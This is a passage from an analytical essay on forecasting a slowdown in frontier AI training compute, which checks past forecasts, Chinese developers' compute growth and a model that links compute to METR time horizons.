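The data-movement date depends on the starting point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph counted three years from late 2024 at growth of 4.2 times a year, which gives late 2027. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. A run of 1e28 FLOP is twenty times as large. At growth of 5 times a year, reaching that size takes 1.9 years from Grok 4's release, which moves the date to mid-2027. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the absolute limit about seven years away, though their growth rate gives nearly eight.

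Several of these limits could apply at once, and their effects would multiply. If in 2028 runs stopped getting longer, the training share stopped rising and budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only at h, even though only Nesov's forecast has a rate that low.

### How to tell whether a slowdown has happened

Scoring a forecast of a "slowdown" requires a measurable definition. One workable definition is that the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of less than 2.5 a year over three years. That threshold is roughly halfway, on a log scale, between the recorded growth rate and 1.4 times a year. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would stay above 3 times a year, so that wouldn't count as a slowdown. For a claim that growth has stopped, the threshold could be 1.2 times a year, about halfway between 1.4 and 1.0, which is no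 growth.

The answer depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten by training compute at release, while some of Epoch AI's trends use the top five. Either definition can hide a slowdown, because if developers turned to smaller runs, most of their new models wouldn't qualify and the trend would be fitted only to the few that did. A score should therefore include the number of new models that qualified.

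Over periods shorter than three years, a slowdown is hard to distinguish from a normal gap between chip releases. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has slowed further since 2024. The change isn't statistically significant, and it may only be a lull before Rubin, for which Nvidia had recorded no sales by July 2026. Under a three-year rule, if a slowdown began at the end of 2027, nobody could confirm it until the end of 2030.

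#### How wide the error is

Developers often don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to fill the gap:

- Use the formula for a training run with an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50%.
- Count the operations from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it needs no guess about utilisation.
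- Work backwards from benchmark scores, using other models whose compute is known.

The third method is unsuitable for scoring this forecast. Better training methods raise a model's score for the same compute, so the compute estimate can be too high.

Epoch AI labels each estimate according to its 90% confidence interval. The last column of the table shows how far apart in time two models must be for us to distinguish growth of 3.3 times a year from 1.4 times by comparing them, assuming the errors in their estimates are independent.

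| Label | 90% interval | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 1.8 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 3.8 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI's *AI models* labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", meaning it may come from leaks, benchmark scores or partial information about the hardware. If that estimate is 2e25 FLOP, the top of its interval is about 6e26, higher than the estimate for Grok 4. Comparing many models reduces the error, and a mistake that affects them all equally, such as a utilisation set too high, doesn't change the growth rate. But Epoch AI has limited data since early 2025 on closed frontier models, which matter most. If the interval for the growth rate includes the threshold, the score should be "unresolved".

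The largest data centres are easier to track than training runs and can serve as a rough substitute. If the capacity of the largest one keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. That is about a quarter below the trend, but builders may still add sites or delay them. The size of a data centre also doesn't determine the size of a training run, because a developer can train at several sites or use only part of one.

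### Common mistakes

- Treating a stall in chips as a stall in compute. Compute stops growing only when spending and the reserves stop too.
- Mixing number formats. The factor of two between 16 and 8 bits is worth seven months of growth at 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for the format. In one of its examples, a model trained for a week on a single V100, not knowing the format or whether the run used Tensor Cores could change the estimate fourfold. Some papers also count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two.
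- Counting a one-time gain as a trend. If a developer doubles its utilisation from 20% to 40% in a year, two more years at that rate would take it to 160% of the chips' peak speed.
- Dismissing every gain as one-time. In a comment under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov warned that much of the long-run improvement in chips probably consists of such gains, and that people call "one-time" the ones they happen to know about. Crossing them all off the list would have predicted a stall in almost any year.
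- Comparing costs that cover different things. With buildings and power included, the $25 billion and the $140 billion become about $42 billion and $200 billion, and growth lasts 1.8 years with h = 1.4, or 1.3 with stalled chips. Setting the full present cost against the hardware-only ceiling gives 1.4 and 1.0 years, and the date comes out several months too early.
- Using the growth of training compute as if it were the growth of systems. With g = 5 instead of 3.3, the lower ceiling lasts only 1.4 years, or 1.1 with stalled chips. That makes money pay for growth that has partly come from longer runs.

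## Checking the estimate against past forecasts and the record since 2025

Since 2018 several people have forecast that growth in training compute would soon slow, and enough time has passed to check most of their forecasts. The forecasters usually named a real obstacle but underestimated how much developers would pay to get around it.

### Replies to OpenAI's 2018 trend

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

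Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the growth in training compute would remain affordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. With hardware getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. On these assumptions, companies could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023. The US government could keep up until 2023 or 2024 by spending 1% of GDP.

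Carey mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold rise in compute as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. This makes his periods 7% to 9% too long and changes the dates by a few months.

OpenAI's trend ended before Carey's deadline. He had assumed that developers would keep up the growth until they ran out of money, but they slowed down long before that. The training run for GPT-4, released in March 2023, used up about $40 million of hardware and energy, one five-hundredth of his $20 billion limit for a company. Carey did call his figures upper bounds and allow for an earlier end. Companies reached the $20 billion limit only in 2026, with systems like the one in Abilene, and so far they have kept going.

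The opposite forecast did much worse. Carey quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who told a US congressional committee in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. That would have meant a training run of about 2e28 FLOP by mid-2023, a thousand times the compute used for GPT-4.

Four years after OpenAI's analysis, Lohn and Musser extended the same trend in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that one training run would cost as much as US GDP by June 2026 if compute per dollar stayed constant, or by May 2027 if it doubled every two years. A complete stall in price-performance therefore brought the date forward by less than a year. They also calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

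By June 2026 the largest training systems cost about a thousandth of American output. Lohn and Musser hadn't expected OpenAI's trend to last that long. They noted that GPT-3 already fell below it and wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun". They were right about that trend, but it would have been wrong to infer that growth would soon fall well below 4 or 5 times a year.

They gave three reasons for a slowdown: cost, the supply of chips, and data congestion between processors. They called the $2 billion needed for a model with 100 trillion parameters "a very high sticker price", but one that a country could afford. By 2024 private companies were building training systems that cost $4–5 billion. On congestion, they reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread a language model over many more chips than they already used. One of the largest models of the time used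 4,480 GPUs, and about three years later the leading systems had 100,000.

### The slowdown that did happen

Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch AI finds that frontier compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since then (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), whereas a single trend fitted to frontier models from 2010 to June 2020 gives a factor of 6.9 a year. A trend with a slowdown fits better than steady growth in all of Epoch AI's resampled datasets. The date of the slowdown is less certain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

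The elevenfold growth OpenAI estimated came partly from its choice of end point. AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master used far more compute than other models of the time, most of it to play games against themselves. Epoch AI leaves both out. Including them lowers its estimate of growth after the slowdown to 3.3 times a year, because the later trend then starts from a higher level.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments used little of the available computing, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. The slowdown is poor evidence for Dettmers's view that chips peaked at about that time. Nvidia had just released the V100, which was six times as fast as the chip before it, so growth in training compute slowed during one of the best periods for chip improvement.

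### The memory limit of 2023

Asterisk projected that compute could grow 631-fold between 2023 and 2030 if the trend continued, 128-fold if it followed Moore's law, or at most threefold if memory was the limit. In the memory-limited case, compute would be only 17 times its 2023 level by 2040.

The threefold figure starts from a model that takes six months to train and spends about two and a half of those months moving data to and from memory. The article assumes a developer won't let this time more than double, and that memory bandwidth keeps growing by a factor of 1.19 a year. This was one of several scenarios, and the article mentions software that could loosen the limit.

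Compute passed the threefold limit by February 2025 at the latest. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and it was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 1e26 FLOP, which is about five times its estimate for GPT-4. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, more than the Asterisk article's limit for 2040. GPT-4's compute is uncertain, but even at the top of the article's range for it, Grok 4 used about 11 times as much.

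The mistake was to apply the growth of one chip's memory bandwidth to a whole cluster. One chip's bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.19 a year, or a little over threefold in seven years, which is almost exactly the limit in the article. But each additional chip adds its own memory bandwidth to the cluster. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, mostly because there are more chips.

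### Dettmers's earlier forecasts

For years, Dettmers has expected hardware to reach its limits soon. In forum comments posted as tim_dettmers while he was a PhD student, probably around 2020, he listed several physical barriers, including the size of atoms, the heat a chip can give off per unit of area, errors in printing small structures, and the speed of light. He expected chips to reach all of them "within a couple of years". He thought two more orders of magnitude of "capability" were realistic, plus one or two from sparse models.

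This forecast is hard to score because "capability" could refer to chips or to training runs. For chips, two orders of magnitude is still a safe limit, since Rubin is 13 times as fast at 16-bit precision as the A100 of 2020. But chips improved fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, which should not have happened if they had reached their physical limits in about 2022.

If he meant training runs, the starting point is GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP. Two orders of magnitude of growth would put the limit at 3e25 FLOP, which Google's Gemini Ultra passed in December 2023. The extra gain from sparse models raises the limit to between 3e26 and 3e27 FLOP. Grok 4 is within that range, and if training runs have kept growing fivefold each year since, the largest passed 3e27 FLOP around September 2026.

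Two of his other expectations were more clearly wrong. He thought developers would soon switch to chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, but the largest training systems still use ordinary packages. He also described stacked memory as almost too unreliable to be worth making, but high-bandwidth memory is stacked, and manufacturers now can't meet demand for it.

His forecasts haven't always been too pessimistic. Dettmers (2023), in *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, expected training in 8-bit numbers to become "relatively common in a couple of months". More than three years later, Nvidia still expected a move to smaller formats and was designing Rubin for it.

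In the same guide, Dettmers accurately predicted how much faster the A100 would be than the V100. He estimated a 1.73-fold speedup from memory bandwidth alone, and got 1.70 for a translation model after correcting Nvidia's benchmarks for differences in setup. Peak speed had risen 2.5-fold, which overstated the improvement for users. He seems better at judging existing chips than at predicting when progress will end.

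### The forecasts in common units

The table shows the size of the largest training run that each forecast implies. The last two rows extend GPT-3's compute at growth rates of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models, which Epoch AI finds in the data up to June 2020.

| Forecast | Date it applies to | Implied largest run (FLOP) | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
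| Brockman: OpenAI's trend continues | mid-2023 | 2e28 | 2e25 (GPT-4) |
| Asterisk: memory-limited case | 2030 | at most 1.4e26 | 5e26 by July 2025 |
| Dettmers: two orders of magnitude | no date | 3e25 | 5e26 by July 2025 |
| Dettmers: including sparse models | no date | 3e26 to 3e27 | 5e26 by July 2025 |
| Earlier growth continues from GPT-3 | March 2023 | 8e24 to 7e25 | 2e25 (GPT-4) |
| Earlier growth continues from GPT-3 | July 2025 | 1e26 to 6e27 | 5e26 (Grok 4) |

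Simple extrapolation did best, although its range for 2025 is so wide that the actual figure would probably have fallen within it anyway. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the training compute of the largest run grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

The well-known forecasts are a small sample, and their mistakes don't prove that the next deadline is wrong. Developers got past the earlier limits mainly by spending more, and they have less room to do that now. The largest experiment in 2018 cost $10 million, so the cost could grow 2,000-fold before reaching Carey's limit for a company. Starting from a $25 billion system, the cost can grow only 31-fold before reaching $770 billion. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust a deadline based on physics alone, but less so for one based on money.

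### The year since Dettmers wrote

Dettmers's window begins in December 2026, so the record so far can't refute his date, though it could show whether growth is already slowing.

On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The last eleven months hardly affect that average. If compute had grown exactly fivefold a year until Dettmers wrote and then stopped growing, a line fitted to evenly spaced models up to November 2026 would still show 4.6-fold annual growth, well inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6. The halt would have to last nearly two years to bring the fitted rate down to 4.

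Individual models are no more help. Grok 4, released five months before the essay, is still the largest training run with a compute estimate. At growth of 5 times a year, the largest run should have reached about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. Nesov's rough figure for the largest models of 2026 is 1e27 FLOP, only twice the estimate for Grok 4. That could mean growth has slowed sharply, but his figure and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 come from different methods, and a twofold error in each would be enough to explain the shortfall.

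#### What developers don't disclose

In its study of compute thresholds, Epoch AI counted 70 notable new models for 2023 and had compute figures for only 44 of them. Developers also announce models some time after training them, and never announce some. The data are least complete for the leading companies' models.

Developers disclose so little that outsiders could barely tell steady growth from a complete halt. A developer with a record-breaking run might have advertised it, so the lack of a published record since July 2025 is weak evidence of a slowdown.

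In May 2025, the study projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its pessimistic scenario and 80 in its optimistic one. A count near 10 at that point would suggest a slowdown, unless the count was low because compute figures were missing for some models.

#### What developers could have trained on

The supply of computing is easier to observe, and it has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the quarter before. Much of that increase came from a change in which chip models Broadcom shipped, but it means better chips were still reaching customers.

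Spending on the largest systems hasn't levelled off either. In the pessimistic scenario of Epoch AI's study, the hardware for the largest cluster would cost $30 billion in 2030. The hardware at Abilene already costs $22–28 billion.

There has also been little time to train a model on the biggest systems. At 40% utilisation, Abilene could complete a run of 4e27 FLOP in about three and a half months. The site only became large enough for that in November 2026, so a model trained on all of it would come out in 2027.

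#### Training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. If it turns out that frontier training compute grew slowly that year, the pauses may be part of the reason.

Even a short delay visibly lowers one year's growth. If compute is growing 5 times a year and a record run finishes two months late, that year's growth is 3.8 times. With a six-month delay, it is 2.2 times. Later growth makes up the shortfall if the developer still carries out the run, but not if it cancels the run or trains a smaller model.

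Chip prices and specifications can help tell the causes of a slowdown apart. A safety pause leaves both unchanged, and the developer still owns the chips it isn't using. If chips were the cause, performance per dollar would stop rising for every buyer, including companies that hadn't paused.

### Developers who can't buy the best chips

The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, so Chinese developers offer a partial test of what happens without them. Epoch AI took the ten largest Chinese models at each point in time and the ten largest from elsewhere, kept only the language and multimodal models, and fitted a trend to each group. The data end in January 2025.

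| Measure | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year since late 2021, ten largest models | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| The same, largest model only | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Growth per year, best fit on one statistical criterion | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Chinese compute grew more slowly on every measure, by margins that ranged from modest to large. If their compute grew 2.9 times a year, Chinese models would need two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies that they used about an eighth as much compute.

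It is unclear how much of the slowdown in China comes from chips. In the main fit, Chinese growth slowed in October 2021, a year before the United States first broadly restricted AI chips. The exact month is uncertain, but at least part of the slowdown may have another cause, such as smaller budgets.

Chinese developers also had access to improving chips during this period. Nvidia sold them the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100, and smugglers brought in other chips. In trade data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia, which is less than the cost of one leading training system in 2024.

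#### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 Blackwell packages. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system reaches about 3e17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 1.8e17 for Nvidia's, but draws about four times as much power. Each Huawei chip is therefore about a third as fast as a Blackwell package, and the Huawei system uses more than twice as much energy per operation.

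At the past growth rate of 1.41 times a year, a threefold difference in chip speed equals more than three years of progress. Judging roughly from Huawei's design, a developer without that progress can reach the same total speed with three times as many chips and more than twice the electricity, if it can get both.

Besides their lower peak speed, Chinese chips have software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training with Western chips whenever they can get them, and face higher costs when they can't. Dettmers himself recommends Huawei's chips only for running finished models, for which he thinks they are more than good enough.

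#### What this implies for a worldwide stall

Chinese developers increased their training compute about threefold a year without free access to the best chips, which suggests that compute need not stop growing when chips stop improving. Their rate is close to the 2.6 times a year that using more chips and training for longer would provide if chip speed stalled.

That similarity is probably a coincidence, because a worldwide stall would be easier on developers than China's situation in one way and harder in two others. Export controls limit how many good chips a Chinese developer can buy, while in a stall anyone with enough money could still order more of the best existing ones. But Chinese developers started with much smaller training runs than the leaders, so they could keep raising their spending for longer than American companies that already pay $25 billion for a system. Chinese developers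 could also still buy improving chips, which no one could do in a worldwide stall.

The Chinese record is therefore a better guide to the first few years of a stall than to what happens once money runs short. A stall among the leading chipmakers might not stop progress in China, since Huawei could keep improving its chips until they were as good as Nvidia's.

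## From slower compute to slower model progress

Users may not notice a slowdown in training compute growth for some time. An AI model's abilities depend on its developer's methods and data as well as its training compute, and methods and data can keep improving after compute growth slows. The main disagreement is about how far they can improve without more compute.

### A forecast that ties progress to compute

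*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The forecast starts from two observations, or "stylised facts". From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months. Research compute, meaning what a developer uses for training and experiments but not for serving users, also grew at a constant rate. The compute figures are for OpenAI and come from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips it used. Two equations connect the observations:

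Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments.
- A is the efficiency of the developer's methods. If A doubles, a training run does as well as one with twice the compute would have done before. A × C is the "effective compute".
- F turns effective compute into a time horizon. The derivation doesn't assume a shape for it.
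- β says how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.
- λ says how much more experiments speed up the search.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If E grows steadily, A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

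Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Since the time horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of "4 times a year" is the square root of 4, or 2 times a year.

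Whitfill et al. put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as much research compute makes it nearly eight times as long, because the extra experiments also improve the methods.

They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within each family use the same methods and differ only in the amount of compute. One common slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. But the test covers only two families, and the gains seem to shrink somewhat for the largest models.

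### The delays it finds

Whitfill and colleagues project future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which they extend at the 2029–2030 rate. They assume that price-performance keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Task length | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
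| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if γ falls as compute grows | 50% | 7 years |

Longer tasks and higher success rates have longer delays because models reach them later, so more of the wait falls in the slow period.

A chip stall would make all these delays longer. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, roughly 3.3 times a year, so under this forecast the time horizon grows as fast as research compute. If a flat budget limited research compute growth to 1.4 times a year, the time horizon would double every 25 months instead of every seven.

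The result depends on the assumption that compute for experiments, not researchers, limits the improvement of methods. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in the model, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including them makes little difference to the result.

AI systems that do research could make the slowdown in model progress much smaller. In the version of the forecast that includes researchers, if growth in research compute slowed from 3.3 to 1.4 times a year while staff kept growing 1.6 times a year, growth of the time horizon would fall by about 60%. If AI made the effective workforce grow 3.3 times a year, it would fall by only about a third. The main forecast assumes this doesn't happen. Outsiders can hardly check how realistic it is, because the best evidence is inside the companies. In autumn 2026, METR assessed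 how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

#### Against the measurements of 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 3.6 hours. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach 6.5 hours in February 2026. METR measured about 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released that month, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI was therefore on the forecast's baseline, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, was about six months ahead of it.

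The baseline now looks too slow for the frontier as a whole. METR put the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably measure how far ahead the newest models are. If the time horizon started growing faster and research compute didn't, something other than compute was driving part of the growth, and a compute slowdown would slow progress less than the forecast implies.

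### Why progress would trail compute by years

Whitfill and colleagues leave out the lag between slower compute growth and slower model progress for simplicity. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* thinks this lag is long, because developers need time to learn how to do much bigger training runs. They have to build the infrastructure, avoid mistakes that ruin a run and find enough data. He also thinks research on methods slows only gradually when the compute for experiments stops growing. He expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

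He guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff today, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve. This is partly because he thinks companies would use what they have more effectively if they weren't always expanding.

The forecast's equations produce a similar lag. If E grew at a logarithmic rate g and then stopped growing, the growth rate of A after t years would be 1/(1 + λgt) of what it was. With earlier growth of 3.3 times a year, g is 1.19. If doubling the compute for experiments doubles the pace of research (λ = 1), that pace halves in about ten months. If it takes four times the compute to double the pace (λ = 0.5), it halves in about 20 months. For it to take the commenter's two to three years, λ would have to be 0.3 to 0.4, or existing compute would have to be used somewhat better, as he describes.

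Progress would continue even if compute stopped growing. After five years, methods would have improved 6- to 14-fold for these two values of λ, and the time horizon would be two to three times as long, compared with 380 times as long on the seven-month trend.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability a year later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of this yearly reduction, with error ranges running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though it says this guess might change from day to day.

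The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 4 or 5 with the Llama models as a reference, but one of its intervals includes no gain.

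At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This is a good measure of how quickly followers can catch up, but followers can train on the output of a stronger model, which somebody has to train first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Gains like that don't push the frontier forward, so the 60× figure is a poor guide to frontier progress after a slowdown.

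The table shows how much the growth rate of effective compute would fall if training compute had been growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. In the first three rows, methods keep improving at the same rate regardless of compute growth, while in the last row their improvement depends on it, as in the time-horizon forecast.

| Yearly gain from methods | Compute slows to 1.4 times a year | Compute stops growing |
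|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 58% slower | 75% slower |
| 3 times | 43% slower | 57% slower |
| 10 times | 29% slower | 38% slower |
| Proportional to compute growth | 77% slower | progress eventually stops |

### Whether better methods need more compute

Edelman and Ho expect slower compute growth to make it harder to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Some methods also depend on compute more directly. They save more in larger training runs, so their benefit grows with compute even if nobody discovers anything new.

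Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and their benefit was about the same at every scale. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models today. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a better one.

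They then extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scale.

This makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline. A sparse Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year as training runs get bigger, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that someone who uses the LSTM as the baseline can mistake growing compute for a steady flow of new algorithms.

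If most gains are of this kind, they would end as soon as training runs stopped growing, rather than two or three years later. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers would find it harder to recognise the next such improvement, because it might look unimpressive in small experiments.

However, their largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers spend billions on data, and some of that spending would keep improving models after a compute slowdown. But a lot of the new data is synthetic, and generating it takes compute too.

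### Compute after pretraining and during use

Developers also use compute after pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from text, and whenever a model works on a request. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. Too little data is public to work out how fast compute after pretraining is growing.

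*Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. It cites an experiment in which the trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. The experiment was done in early 2025, when developers had done little of this training. Time horizons have grown rapidly since then, which makes a tight limit on what reinforcement learning can add less likely, though it doesn't show how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning.

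A developer could still let its models think for longer during a slowdown, since this needs no new training run. But longer thinking uses more compute on every request, drawn from the same stock of chips as training. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which helps. A chip stall would remove the part of that decline that comes from better hardware, but not the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods.

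### Whether linear progress needs exponential resources

Dettmers holds that linear progress needs exponential resources, and scaling laws mostly support this for training compute. Part of a model's loss (its prediction error) is unavoidable, and the rest shrinks in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 and cite another study's 0.154. With these exponents, ten times as much compute removes 19% to 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes between 90 and 1,700 times as much compute. Each further tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before, so progress by this measure is a little slower than Dettmers's rule implies.

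The rule looks different for time horizons. With fixed methods, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the training compute, so the time horizon grows exponentially if compute does. Neither metric measures how much more useful the better model is.

The rule also gives no date for the end of progress. Compute that grows by a factor of 1.4 a year is still growing exponentially, so progress would continue at about a quarter of its old speed. Even if compute stopped growing, progress would end only if methods also stopped improving.

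On methods, Dettmers does argue that related ideas mostly refine one another and so add little. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements gives a 21.7-fold gain, but together they achieved only a 7.9-fold gain. However, the Transformer changed the exponent itself, which reduced the compute needed for every later step. Dettmers thinks the Transformer is close to physically optimal, which would make another such change unlikely, but he offers no measurement of how close.

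Scaling laws also assume fresh data of the same quality. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, sparse models use compute more efficiently but may need up to six times as much text per active parameter as dense models. A run of 5e28 FLOP in 2028 could need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion repeated 14 times. Earlier research found that repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but that the benefit fades by about fifteen repetitions. More compute might therefore produce less progress than scaling laws predict, even before compute growth slows.

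However, Dettmers himself notes that two small developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, reached frontier performance without many resources, and he warns that large clusters could become a liability if software improves models more than scaling does. If he is right, models could keep improving after training compute stops growing.
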